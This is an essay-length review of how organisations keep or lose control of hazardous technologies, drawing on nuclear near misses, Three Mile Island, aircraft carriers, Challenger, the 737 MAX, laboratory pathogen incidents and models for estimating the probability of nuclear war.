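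Much supports this reading. A warning that goes no further than a duty officer is several decisions away from a war. In 1979 and 1980 the alert forces took the steps they would take in any alarm, and all of them were reversible. Bomber crews, for example, can switch off their engines. In 1973 a prime minister rejected a proposal for a nuclear demonstration. Considering options is part of a leader's job, and it would be odd to count a refusal as evidence that control had nearly failed.

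The reading also fits the economist Thomas Schelling's theory of how leaders behave. Schelling thought that people become more careful as they approach the brink of mutual destruction, and that accidents do not start nuclear wars because somebody still has to decide to fight one. When the director Stanley Kubrick asked him for a plausible path to nuclear war, he could not think of one. Katzenstein (2025) tells this story in *The Missiles of 1962* as a critic of Schelling, but his account of the Cuban crisis supports part of the theory. Kennedy and Khrushchev came to fear an unintended war more than they feared each other, and made a deal.

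Other sceptics differ over when the threat was real. Gavin (2020) writes in *How Dangerous?* that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban crisis. Stigler (2016) questions in *The Danger of False Peril* how serious the threat was even then. Kennedy put the chance of war "between one in three and even". His estimate is evidence of how the crisis felt to the person with the most authority in it, but he had no way to measure the chance.

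Benoît Pélopidas, who co-wrote the Chatham House study, argues that luck matters in nuclear crises. *The unbearable lightness of luck* (Pélopidas, 2017) reviews research on how far anyone can predict or control these crises and examines three ways in which people have failed to learn from them. Its main historical evidence is how people in France experienced the Cuban missile crisis and how their interpretation of it changed. Pélopidas chose France because he sees there an acute form of an overconfidence that other nuclear powers share. He disputes the assumption that nuclear weapons automatically frighten leaders into caution, and argues that confidence in leaders' ability to control a crisis is itself dangerous because it makes them more willing to enter one.

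Katzenstein adds that prudent leadership only partly explains how the 1962 crisis ended. Base commanders and submarine captains were crucial in stopping escalations that neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev had ordered. Good deliberation in the White House does not explain the outcome well either, since Kennedy's advisers failed to agree in ten days of meetings and he made part of the deal without most of them knowing. If the 17-to-1 American advantage in nuclear weapons had worked as theory predicts, Khrushchev would not have sent the missiles. But Katzenstein points out that a theory of irrational leaders also fails, since such leaders would have lashed out under that much stress.

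Tertrais and Pélopidas partly disagree about what counts as luck. If Petrov was careful, Tertrais can credit the outcome to prudence. Pélopidas can reply that it was luck that a careful officer was on duty, since nobody had arranged it. Both descriptions can be true, but they lead to different expectations, because institutions can select and train people for prudence but cannot ensure that the next coincidence is fortunate.

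The absence of a nuclear war does not settle how dangerous these cases were. If each of the thirteen Chatham House cases had carried an independent one in twenty chance of ending in nuclear use, the chance of avoiding it in all of them would still have been about 51 per cent (0.95^13). The details of each case matter more, and close study of them has strengthened the sceptics' position. It suggests that Petrov was less solitary, and the Soviet leadership less frightened in 1983, than earlier accounts implied. The submarine cases are harder to dismiss because B-59 had a nuclear weapon on board, no contact with Moscow and a captain who thought the war had started, although the most vivid details come largely from one man's memory.

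### What a case history can establish

A single case is enough to disprove a claim that something cannot happen. Minot showed that a series of required checks can miss a nuclear warhead, and the 1991 coup showed that a nuclear state's president can be cut off from its forces. There is at least one reasonably well-documented failure at each level, from technician to head of government.

Estimating how often safeguards fail also requires knowing how often they could have failed. Minot was one mistaken loading among an unpublished number of correct ones. Petrov's alarm was one of many, but nobody outside the Soviet command knows how many, or how other officers dealt with theirs. The political scientist Andrew Bennett argues that a fuller list of close calls could help to set a lower limit on nuclear risk, since secrecy presumably hides others. That works only if the listed incidents really were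 close calls, which Tertrais denies. Adding harmless alarms would raise the count without raising the risk, so estimating a yearly probability from these cases requires further assumptions.

Some biases in the record of nuclear near misses understate the danger, and others exaggerate it. Governments hide embarrassing incidents, and officials responsible for a mistake seldom volunteer the details. But an officer who prevented a disaster has good reason to tell the story, and the danger tends to grow with each retelling. Writers also compile lists of near misses, while few people have compiled the false alarms that an officer dismissed after checking a second screen.

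These cases cannot show that catastrophe is inevitable either, because in every one of them something failed but something else held. A pessimist has to argue that everything will one day fail together, and the nearest example is the 1991 coup, in which one group of men came to hold all three briefcases. But the thirteen cases also cannot show that something will always hold. Bennett suggests comparing the cases that stayed well short of nuclear use with those in which leaders came much closer to it, to find out which conditions matter. For false alarms, it is already fairly clear that having a second source of information to check quickly matters. In 1979 a second sensor showed within six minutes that there was no attack, whereas Savitsky had only the explosions against his hull and a colleague who told him to wait.

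## Field studies and disaster inquiries: how organisations keep or lose control

How an organisation works day to day partly determines whether a cautious officer or a second sensor is in place when an alarm sounds. Sociologists have studied this by investigating disasters and by observing hazardous work that goes well. Charles Perrow, who studied disasters, concluded that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. A group at Berkeley who observed sailors landing jets on ships was much more hopeful about preventing such accidents.

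### Three Mile Island and the normal accident

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, pumps stopped sending water to the steam generators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left two valves closed after maintenance, which blocked the water. Pressure rose in the reactor. As designed, a relief valve opened to lower the pressure, and control rods stopped the chain reaction. Then the relief valve stuck open, and the reactor began to lose its cooling water.

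A light on the control panel went out because the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took this to mean that it had closed. Other pumps were automatically forcing water into the reactor, but the instruments showed a high water level in the pressuriser, a tank that keeps the cooling water under pressure. The operators had been trained never to let that tank fill up, so they cut the flow while the core was running dry. More than two hours passed before anybody blocked the leak. About half the core melted, though the containment building held and little radiation escaped.

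Perrow built the theory of his book *Normal Accidents* (1984) around this case. Each failure was small, and most had a backup. Together they produced a situation that nobody in the control room could understand in time, and he thought it unfair to blame the operators for missing what became clear only afterwards. He attributed such accidents to two properties of systems. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see. Tight coupling means that trouble in one part spreads quickly to others, with little time or slack to stop it.

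Designers cannot foresee every interaction between a plant's parts because there are too many possible combinations. A plant with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Nearly all of these combinations are harmless, but nobody can test them all to find the harmful ones.

Perrow's most original argument concerns who should be in charge. When trouble spreads fast, everyone has to carry out a rehearsed response at once, which calls for central control. When parts interact in unexpected ways, the people closest to them need the freedom to investigate and depart from the rehearsed response. He sorted systems accordingly:

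| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Simple interactions | Most factories: central or local control can work | Dams: central control |
| Complex interactions | Universities: local control | Nuclear plants: both at once |

An organisation can hardly train people both to obey instantly and to question what they have learned. The operators at Three Mile Island made the wrong decision by following their training on the pressuriser.

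Safety devices may not help, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. Engineers added zirconium plate to the Fermi reactor near Detroit to spread out the fuel if it ever melted. In 1966 a piece of the plate broke loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

Perrow judged technologies with these properties by weighing the worst accident each could cause against what people would lose without it. On that basis he would have abandoned nuclear weapons and nuclear power, restricted genetic engineering, and kept aviation and chemical plants while improving them.

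Perrow's classification of systems has held up less well than his account of the accident. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) points out that he put aircraft and nuclear weapons among the complex, tightly coupled systems. Yet airliners seldom crash, and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. Mining, which he rated as loosely coupled, has always been dangerous. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have worked backwards, inferring from a low accident rate that a system "must" be loosely coupled, which would let the theory fit any accident record.

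Leveson and colleagues also object that complexity and coupling belong to particular designs, whereas Perrow assigned them to whole industries. Engineers can often loosen the coupling or remove a hazard, which does not add parts that might interact. This weakens the inference from "accidents happen in complex systems" to "accidents are inevitable in this technology".

The Three Mile Island accident may not have been the kind of surprise the theory requires. Eighteen months earlier, a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer, and the operators there had also cut the emergency water too soon. That reactor was running at only 9 per cent power, and the operators found the leak in time. An engineer at the manufacturer urged the company to warn other plants, but it had still not done so when the valve stuck at Three Mile Island.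 The sociologist Andrew Hopkins later argued that ignored warnings like these explain the accident better than complexity does. This explanation is also more hopeful, because companies can learn to pass on warnings.

### Watching work that goes well

In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts of the University of California, Berkeley, noticed that some hazardous organisations had far fewer accidents than Perrow's theory implied. They first studied air traffic control, the power grid of the Pacific Gas and Electric Company (PG&E) and two US Navy aircraft carriers, and later added PG&E's nuclear plant at Diablo Canyon. According to Bourrier (2011), in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project*, they were reluctant to accept Wildavsky's view that trial and error is the best way to manage risk. They were interested in organisations where a single error could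 be disastrous.

Aircraft carriers looked like the hardest case for keeping control. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) quotes an officer who likened a carrier to San Francisco's airport shrunk to one short, rocking runway, wet with salt water and oil. Many of the crew are about 20 years old, and nearly all of them leave within about forty months. Half the officers leave each year, and by the usual standards of management all this should lead to disaster.

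The researchers found that the formal hierarchy relaxed during flight operations. Even the lowest-ranked sailor on deck had the authority and the duty to stop all flights if he saw a danger. His superiors might criticise his judgment afterwards, but they would not punish him for being wrong, and they often congratulated him in public if he was right. People talked constantly over several channels, and experienced listeners noticed at once when something departed from the routine. Nearly everyone on the ship was teaching a junior while learning the next job.

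They observed how the crew set the arresting gear, the cables that catch a landing aircraft. Four engines control the cables, and each must be set for the aircraft's weight. Separate teams set them by hand in different compartments, so only an error in the control tower could make all four wrong, and the tower had its own checks. As many as a dozen people might be listening in. Engineers want this kind of redundancy, in which the design removes most shared causes of failure. By April 1987 the carrier *Enterprise* had recorded 250,000 such landings, with about a million individual settings, and no loss of an aircraft because of a wrong setting.

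Air traffic controllers rely more on distance. Rochlin and colleagues note that fixed rules, such as keeping aircraft five miles apart, err broadly on the side of safety. La Porte and Paula Consolini reported in a 1991 article that when traffic gets heavy, colleagues gather behind the busy controller to watch for conflicts he might miss, and rank matters less than who understands the situation. Bourrier studied four nuclear plants, including Diablo Canyon, and found that workers often departed from formal procedures at some and seldom did at others. She attributed much of the difference to how each plant organised its work.

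The Berkeley researchers and their successors drew a set of practices from such studies. *High reliability organizations* (2019), a blog post on the debate, sets out a well-known summary of them from Sagan's 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*. Organisations should have several independent ways to notice and correct an error, and should let people close to a danger act on it. They should recruit for a culture of safety, train continuously, learn from near misses as well as accidents, and imagine failures that have not happened yet.

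The most ambitious version of the Berkeley view is that an organisation can be far more reliable than anyone in it. The sailors were no more perfect than other people their age, and their ship worked because somebody usually caught each mistake before it mattered. If that is right, human weakness alone does not show that disaster will follow. Roberts proposed a demanding test, under which an organisation is highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not.

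Even so, operations that are "close to failure-free" still fail occasionally. Experienced crew members told the researchers that the whole fleet had made perhaps six or seven serious errors with the arresting gear in twenty years. That is about one error in a million settings, or one every three years. A navy can tolerate losing an aircraft that often, but the same error rate would be too high for a technology whose failure could end civilisation.

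Leveson and colleagues add that these organisations do not refute Perrow, because most of them are not tightly coupled. Air traffic control is safe because engineers divided the sky into separate sectors and left room between aircraft for controllers to correct mistakes. In peacetime, aircraft carriers can delay planes or send them elsewhere. This weakens the Berkeley group's case against Perrow, but it is encouraging for anyone trying to make a technology safer, because people can choose to build in slack.

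### Sagan's test in the nuclear archives

Scott Sagan treated the two bodies of work as rival theories and tested them on American nuclear weapons. He meant this to be a hard test for Perrow, because officers had strong reasons to prevent an accident, plenty of money and strict discipline, and no weapon had gone off by mistake. If the optimists were right, the files should show backups catching errors and commanders learning lessons, whereas if Perrow was right, they should show safeguards failing together or causing new problems.

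Sagan searched formerly classified archives and found close calls unknown to outsiders. One chapter covers an accident that shows how redundancy can backfire. In the 1960s the air force kept a B-52 bomber flying near its missile-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so that the crew could report whether silence from the base meant an attack or a broken cable. In January 1968 one of these bombers, carrying four hydrogen bombs, caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base. The bombs' conventional explosives went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. If the aircraft had hit the base, commanders would have lost the radar and its backup at the same moment, just as they would in a Soviet attack.

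In the abstract of a conference paper, *Limits of safety*, Sagan blamed accidents on three conditions. Complexity means that extra safety devices often introduce hidden common-cause failures, and tight coupling means that one failure quickly leads to others. The third condition, which goes beyond the technical core of Perrow's theory, is that people inside the organisation have their own interests, and these limit what it learns from accidents. An officer who expects blame for a near miss has a reason to describe it as proof that the safeguards worked. Sagan also expected new nuclear states to run a greater risk of accidents than the United States had.

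Sagan concluded that Perrow was the better guide. Leveson and colleagues doubt that the archives can settle the question, because the air force's near misses could be evidence either of luck or of defences that worked. The Thule crash refutes the idea that adding a backup always helps, but it cannot show how often adding one makes things worse.

La Porte replied in 1994 that the two theories were not competitors and that his group's research followed on from Perrow's. Perrow disagreed, and he also suspected the Berkeley researchers of having become too close to the people they studied. La Porte was partly right that the theories are compatible, because an organisation can go a long time between accidents and still have one eventually. Rochlin would have preferred the term "reliability-seeking", which claims less about results. But the theories still lead to different advice. A follower of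 Perrow will want to close a plant that has the wrong structure, while a follower of La Porte will want to study how the best plants avoid accidents. Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, finds that the core arguments have hardly changed.

### Challenger and the acceptance of small faults

Many disasters have simpler causes than Three Mile Island. Bourrier notes that Perrow applied his theory to very few accidents, and he did not count the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* among them. In *1984–2014. Normal Accidents. Was Charles Perrow Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Le Coze (2015) reports the criticism that Perrow's emphasis on technology is too narrow to explain the social side of accidents. *Challenger* is the standard example of that side.

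The space shuttle's booster rockets were built in sections, with two rubber O-rings sealing each joint. According to the design, hot gas should never have damaged the rings, but from 1981 engineers found scorched ones on some of the boosters they recovered. Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) traces their response. Each time, they formally recorded a danger, analysed the damage, calculated that the joint still had a margin of safety and formally accepted the risk. The next shuttle then flew. Damage that had once alarmed the engineers became something they expected, a process Vaughan calls the normalisation of deviance.

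On the evening of 27 January 1986, with freezing weather forecast, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's boosters, advised against launching Challenger. They thought cold would stiffen the rubber rings that sealed the booster joints, and no shuttle had flown below 53 °F (12 °C). NASA managers challenged their evidence. Thiokol's managers asked for a break, overruled their engineers and approved the launch. The next morning Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

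Vaughan found that managers had followed NASA's rules when they decided to launch Challenger, although many people assumed they had broken them to keep to a schedule. The rules required engineers to support an objection with data, and the Thiokol engineers had an intuition and a few inconclusive charts. They had also helped to approve the same seals on earlier flights. If Vaughan's account is right, firing bad managers would have changed little, because the next ones would have inherited the same records and habits. But her account may understate the managers' responsibility. The engineers objected strongly the night before the launch, and the managers in effect asked them to prove that it was unsafe, when NASA normally asked for proof that a launch was safe.

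Redundancy helped people feel safe before the Challenger disaster. Leveson and colleagues explain that officials counted on the second O-ring to hold if the first failed, but the first ring's failure led the second to fail too. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission on the disaster, found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The shuttle's 24 successful flights were far too few to show which group was right.

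NASA redesigned the joint, and that fault did not recur. But the organisation continued to accept other faults that had not yet killed anyone. Managers grew used to pieces of foam breaking off the fuel tank and hitting the shuttle, and in 2003 one such strike led to the loss of *Columbia* and the deaths of another seven people. The programme ended with two shuttles lost in 135 flights.

### The 737 MAX and a regulator that relied on the manufacturer

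A regulator is supposed to notice problems that a company has come to accept. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new aircraft but does not have enough people to check every part, so it authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to carry out checks on its behalf. The manufacturer still pays these employees.

Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. The aircraft carried two sensors to measure the angle between its nose and the airflow, but MCAS used only one at a time. On 29 October 2018 a false reading made MCAS push a Lion Air jet's nose down repeatedly until the jet crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines jet crashed in much the same way, killing 157.

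A 2020 inquiry by a committee of the US House of Representatives found that Boeing had assumed pilots would react to a fault within four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this and did not tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the authorised employees who answered reported undue pressure. Boeing also had a financial reason to present MCAS as a minor change, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off the price of each aircraft if pilots needed simulator training.

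FAA managers sometimes sided with Boeing against their own specialists. Several FAA experts wanted better protection for the MAX's rudder cables in case an engine broke apart, but managers overruled them after Boeing objected. The cables played no part in either crash, but the dispute is evidence of how the FAA made decisions.

The decision to keep the aircraft flying after the Lion Air crash is harder to excuse. FAA analysts estimated after the crash that, without a fix, the fleet might have about fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency reminded pilots of the emergency procedure and gave Boeing time to rewrite the software. The second crash came less than five months after the first. China's regulator grounded the aircraft the next day, and most others followed before the FAA did. If every country had relied on the FAA, the jets would have flown for longer.

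Delegation cannot be the whole explanation, because the FAA had used manufacturers' employees for decades while flying became much safer. The arrangement works tolerably when engineers on both sides are willing to deliver bad news, but it gives little protection when the company punishes them for it. The aviation system did correct itself, but only after two crashes, when regulators grounded the MAX for twenty months.

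### Cases chosen by their outcome

The Thiokol engineers made a statistical mistake that researchers can make too. When they looked for a link between cold and damaged O-rings, they considered only flights with damage. Some of these had taken off in warm weather, so the link looked weak. If they had included the undamaged flights, they would have seen damage on all four of the coldest flights and on only three of about twenty warmer ones.

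Disaster inquiries also lack comparison cases. Suppose 100 plants tolerate a known fault and five of them have a disaster. Investigators will find the tolerated fault in all five and may well call it the cause. They will not visit the other 95, where engineers may have been right to tolerate it. Every complicated machine has known faults, and an organisation that stopped for each one would never operate. Vaughan's account explains how *Challenger* was lost, but not how likely an organisation with similar habits is to have a disaster.

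Reliability studies have the opposite gap. Bourrier explains that the Berkeley group decided in advance which organisations were highly reliable and never meant to compare them with a large sample. The practices the group found may be just as common in organisations that later fail. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, acknowledges that the units the group studied were not necessarily representative of the organisations around them. *Enterprise* itself had recently run aground on a rock off San Diego. Rochlin and colleagues thought this might have been partly because two exercises that were usually separate had been combined.

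PG&E is a more painful example. In 2018 a worn hook on one of its transmission lines broke and started a fire that destroyed the town of Paradise, California, and in 2020 the company pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter. The fire came three decades after the Berkeley studies began and involved the upkeep of the lines, whereas the researchers had watched people managing the grid. Still, watching a well-run control room would have taught an observer little about the condition of the hooks.

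Good practices can also lapse quickly. In 2001, during a demonstration for civilian guests, the American submarine *Greeneville* surfaced under a Japanese training ship near Hawaii, killing nine people. An article published by the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (2003) describes how crew members did not question their captain, although their jobs required them to, and how the culture of reliability disappeared within hours.

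Better evidence would come from studies that chose similar organisations before their outcomes were known and followed them for years. Comparisons like Bourrier's, across plants that do the same work, are a step in that direction. Such studies would be harder for technologies that could end civilisation, because few organisations handle them and no such catastrophe has occurred.

### Running something nobody has run before

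Rochlin and colleagues wrote that nobody could design the way an aircraft carrier works, because nobody knows all of it, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to copy a carrier's reliability onto something new. Sailors learned it at sea over decades and wrote little of it down, and what they did write is largely a list of past mistakes, some of them deadly. In 1967 a fire on the carrier *Forrestal* killed 134 people. When the Soviet Union was preparing its first large carrier, the researchers expected it to need several training cycles of two or three years each to approach Western performance, and to lose lives on the way.

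The skill also fades without practice. The researchers followed one carrier whose training the navy had cut by two weeks to save money. The crew coped, but the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher. The researchers described the navy as a "can-do" organisation that is reluctant to admit it is not ready. They also noted that commanders accept risks in wartime that they would refuse in peace, so a record from peacetime exercises may be a poor guide to a crisis.

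Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that the Berkeley findings have limited use for complex, high-risk systems. How useful they are depends on how much relevant experience staff can gain. People in a laboratory that stores dangerous viruses open freezers and change filters every day, so they can build habits and learn from small mistakes. Missile crews can rehearse a launch thousands of times, but they have no experience of fighting a nuclear war. At a company that builds a more capable AI system every few months, even the most experienced staff learned on systems that behaved differently.

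Some practices need no operating history. Engineers can leave slack in a new design or remove a hazard before anyone has had an accident with it, and a manager can give the most junior employee the right to stop work, as on a carrier's flight deck. That right is harder to copy than it looks. A needless stop on a carrier usually delays work by a few minutes, and the sailor's superiors have promised not to punish him. A technician who halts a product launch may delay it by months and lose the company its lead over a rival, and he will learn only afterwards whether his managers keep the same promise.

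## Incident counts: laboratory infections and estimates of nuclear war

Pathogen laboratories are the best source for an observed failure rate, because thousands of people handle dangerous microbes every working day and some are infected by them. Nobody has fought a nuclear war since 1945, so analysts have to estimate its likelihood from crises and false alarms.

### Infections and escapes

Manheim and Lewis's *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (2022) lists 71 events, including deliberate attacks as well as accidents, involving pathogens that could serve as weapons or that need similar safeguards. Its sources are an American environmental impact statement, official reports to Congress, news stories, and records that the Sunshine Project, a campaign group, obtained through information requests.

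*Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) reports 309 infections among laboratory workers and students, eight of them fatal, and 16 pathogen escapes, all found by searching medical journals and biosafety databases. The longest review, *Tracking the Threat, 50 Years of Laboratory-Acquired Infections* (Zavaleta-Monestel, Rojas-Chinchilla and colleagues, 2025), draws on 234 studies.

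Canada has better data than a literature search can provide, because every licensed laboratory there has had to report exposures to the government since the end of 2015. The government also knows how many licences are active, so a rate can be calculated. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) reports 71 confirmed exposures among 1,052 licences, or about one for every 15 licences in a year. The exposures affected 132 people and led to one confirmed infection and two suspected ones.

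| Review | Years | What it counted | Share put down to human error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manheim and Lewis | 1975–2016 | 71 high-risk events | No overall figure |
| Blacksell and colleagues | 2000–2021 | 309 infections, 16 escapes | Procedural error in 69% of infections |
| Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues | 1974–2024 | About 435 incidents | Procedural error in about 30% of incidents |
| Tran and colleagues | 2024, Canada only | 71 exposures | "Human factors" in 62% of exposures |

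The percentages differ so much partly because the reviews count different things. Blacksell and colleagues count infected people, so a few big outbreaks strongly affect their percentages. Of the roughly 214 infections they attribute to procedural error, 150 involved *Salmonella* Typhimurium, a bacterium that causes food poisoning, and many of those infected were students in American teaching laboratories. Without that bacterium, the share of infections attributed to procedural error drops from 69 to about 41 per cent. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues count incidents, and they separate "procedural errors" from "accidents". They classify about a third of incidents as accidents, and about another third have no stated cause.

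The Canadian figures suggest that the question is badly posed. A laboratory there can report several causes for one exposure, and the average was more than two. Human factors, meaning that somebody took a shortcut or made a slip, were involved in 62 per cent of exposures. Missing, wrong or ignored written procedures were involved in 38 per cent, poor training in 32 per cent, and poor management or oversight in 28 per cent. Most of these other causes are human failures too, committed earlier and by more senior people. A statistic for "human error" therefore depends heavily on how far up the organisation the investigator looked.

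People can also do everything right and still get infected. Manheim and Lewis cite a review that found no direct cause for most laboratory infections. In one Australian case, a mosquito gave dengue fever to a researcher who was wearing the proper protective equipment and had apparently made no mistake.

The victims aren't mostly beginners either. Three quarters of the people affected in Canada in 2024 were technicians, with a median of 8.5 years of laboratory experience. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine incidents in which most of those infected were well educated and experienced. This doesn't mean experience is useless, since experienced people may do most of the dangerous work.

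### What the counts miss

Only three of Manheim and Lewis's 71 events appeared in an earlier review of the medical literature. Accidents may go unreported because workers expect blame, laboratories fear for their funding, and governments fear for their reputations. The American biological weapons programme had 423 infections between 1943 and 1969, and outsiders learned the number only decades later.

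An anonymous survey in Belgium, which Manheim and Lewis also describe, suggests that public records can miss nearly all laboratory infections. The public record contained three, while respondents reported another 74 to 95 over about five years, including 19 to 26 that involved more dangerous pathogens such as tuberculosis and rabies. The survey covered hospital laboratories as well as research laboratories, so it doesn't justify multiplying every other count by 25 or 30.

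Under-reporting also makes trends hard to interpret, because a safety campaign that persuades people to report their mistakes will make the figures look worse. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues found fewer incidents from 2021 onwards but call the decline inconclusive. In Canada, the rate of exposures in 2024 was higher than the average for 2016 to 2023, though the difference could be due to chance. Canadian public health laboratories had by far the highest rate that year, about 262 exposures per 1,000 licences, which may be because their work is riskier or because they report more honestly.

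Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues criticise the earlier reviews for relying partly on news stories and blog posts. Their concern about reliability is fair, but a reviewer who accepts only journal articles will miss most incidents.

### Most incidents are small, and a few are enormous

Nearly all exposures end harmlessly. American laboratories sent 639 reports of possible releases to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention between 2004 and 2010. According to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, 11 of these involved infections, none of which was fatal or spread to anyone else. *Biosafety and biosecurity for Burkholderia pseudomallei and Burkholderia mallei* reports 160 American exposure events between 2008 and 2024 involving *B. pseudomallei*, a soil bacterium that can kill. The events affected 855 staff, none of whom developed the disease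 the bacterium causes.

This is good evidence that several layers of protection work. It is weaker evidence about the risk of epidemics, because 11 infections without onward spread are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with up to a 24 per cent chance of spread per infection. The risk also depends on the pathogen. Blacksell and colleagues list three escapes of the SARS virus in 2003 and 2004. One person fell ill in each of Singapore and Taiwan, but there were 11 cases in Beijing, and the mother of an infected researcher died.

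In 2019 a vaccine factory in the Chinese city of Lanzhou used expired disinfectant, and its exhaust carried *Brucella* bacteria into the surrounding area. The leak infected 10,528 people. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues count about 11,900 laboratory infections in fifty years, so this leak caused nearly nine in ten of them. A reviewer in 2018 would have found fewer than 1,400 infections and could not have predicted a leak of this size from them.

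The list may also include a much larger event, the return in 1977 of an influenza strain that had disappeared in the 1950s. It infected millions of people. Manheim and Lewis consider it nearly certain that people reintroduced the strain, but it is unclear whether this happened through a vaccine trial, a laboratory accident or something worse. In 2004 and 2005 a company that made test kits for laboratories put the 1957 pandemic strain in them instead of a harmless one. The kits went to more than 6,000 laboratories around the world. No infections followed, though most people under 50 had presumably never been exposed to that virus.

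When one event can cause more harm than all the others combined, average past harm is a poor predictor of future harm. Incident counts are therefore much more useful for estimating how often containment fails than how bad the worst failure will be.

### A drain with too many owners

Blacksell and colleagues attribute ten of the 16 escapes they list to procedural error and only one to engineering. That one was the 2007 release of foot-and-mouth virus from Pirbright, in southern England, and even there the underlying cause had little to do with engineering.

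A publicly funded research institute and Merial, a vaccine maker, both worked with the virus on the site. Merial treated its waste with citric acid, which was known not to kill all the virus, so the waste then ran through a pipe to a second treatment plant run by the institute. Official investigators found that the old pipes very likely leaked. Virus probably reached the surface when heavy rain flooded the drains, and lorries from a building project probably carried contaminated mud past nearby farms. Farmers lost their herds, and restrictions on British meat exports lasted for months.

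The pipe was part of the containment until the waste reached the second plant. It carried the company's waste across the institute's site, and the two had discussed repairs for years without agreeing who would pay. The government department that licensed the work was also one of the institute's main customers. Containment could fail without a technician making a mistake on the day, because each organisation could regard the pipe as someone else's responsibility and the department did not make them settle the matter.

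### Lapses at the agency that inspects others

The CDC handles dangerous pathogens and helps run the programme that inspects other American laboratories. In June 2014 one of its laboratories treated anthrax bacteria with acid, checked for surviving bacteria after only 24 hours, and sent samples to two other CDC laboratories. Staff there believed the bacteria were dead and handled them without protection. About a week later, a scientist happened to notice growth on plates still in the incubator. Around 80 people might have been exposed, though nobody fell ill.

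The agency's report a month later found that no supervisor had approved a written plan for the work, and that a harmless strain would have done just as well. The same laboratory had also sent out live anthrax by mistake in 2006. During the inquiry, senior managers learned that a CDC influenza laboratory had contaminated a sample of mild bird flu with the deadly H5N1 strain and sent it to a poultry laboratory. Some staff had known of the contamination for about six weeks.

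The director, Thomas Frieden, temporarily closed both laboratories and halted shipments from the agency's high-containment laboratories. He told Congress that the CDC had failed to see a pattern. That seems right, and the pattern extended beyond the CDC. Manheim and Lewis recount that in 2004 researchers in Oakland injected 50 mice with anthrax they thought was dead, and 49 of the mice quickly died. In 2015 an army laboratory in Utah was found to have been shipping live anthrax that it also thought was dead. Each organisation could have learned from the one before, as the operators at Three Mile Island could have learned from Davis-Besse.

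### The anthrax letters

Safety rules assume that laboratory workers want to follow them. In the autumn of 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and senators. Twenty-two people became infected and five died. The FBI first pursued Steven Hatfill, a former army scientist, and the government later paid him a settlement of several million dollars. The FBI then concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the army's laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, had carried out the attack alone. Ivins killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him.

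The evidence does not justify treating the case as solved, as Manheim and Lewis do. The case never reached a jury, and in 2011 a panel of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. Some of Ivins's colleagues doubted that he could have made the powder in his laboratory without anyone noticing. However, a panel of psychiatrists who read his medical records thought that the FBI was probably right, and that his history should have kept him away from anthrax.

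The doubts are more about the man than about the type of threat. The spores belonged to a strain that American laboratories used for research, so they very likely came from one, and whoever made the powder had considerable skill. Manheim and Lewis point out that no terrorist group is known to have used a pathogen of this kind successfully. Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult, tried to attack Tokyo with anthrax in 1993 and failed.

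The US government responded to the attack by expanding research on such pathogens. By 2010 more than 10,600 people had approval to work with the most dangerous ones. If one approved person in 100,000 became an attacker each year, a workforce of that size would produce an attacker about once a decade. Manheim and Lewis therefore suggest training fewer people to grow these organisms. This would slow work on vaccines and treatments, which also protect against natural outbreaks and hostile states. Their argument is strongest for the small part of the research that involves making weapon-like samples.

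### Estimating a war that has not happened

For nuclear war, an estimate has to start from events that might have led to one. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, describe 14 scenarios, such as a deliberate first strike during a conventional war, or a radar crew mistaking a research rocket for a missile. In a model of this sort, the yearly rate of nuclear war is

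λ = f₁q₁ + f₂q₂ + … + f₁₄q₁₄

where f is how often each scenario begins in an average year, and q is the chance that it ends in war. To help with f, they collected 60 historical incidents. They declined to fill in q, because historians disagree about how close the incidents came, and they thought any figure would involve too much guesswork. So their model has no probability at the end of it.

They also explain why q depends on the circumstances as well as the incident. A government uses nuclear weapons when its inclination to do so crosses some threshold, and both change with events. The same false alarm is more dangerous during a war scare, when the inclination is already high, or under a leader whose threshold is low. Multiplying the number of alarms by an average q hides these differences.

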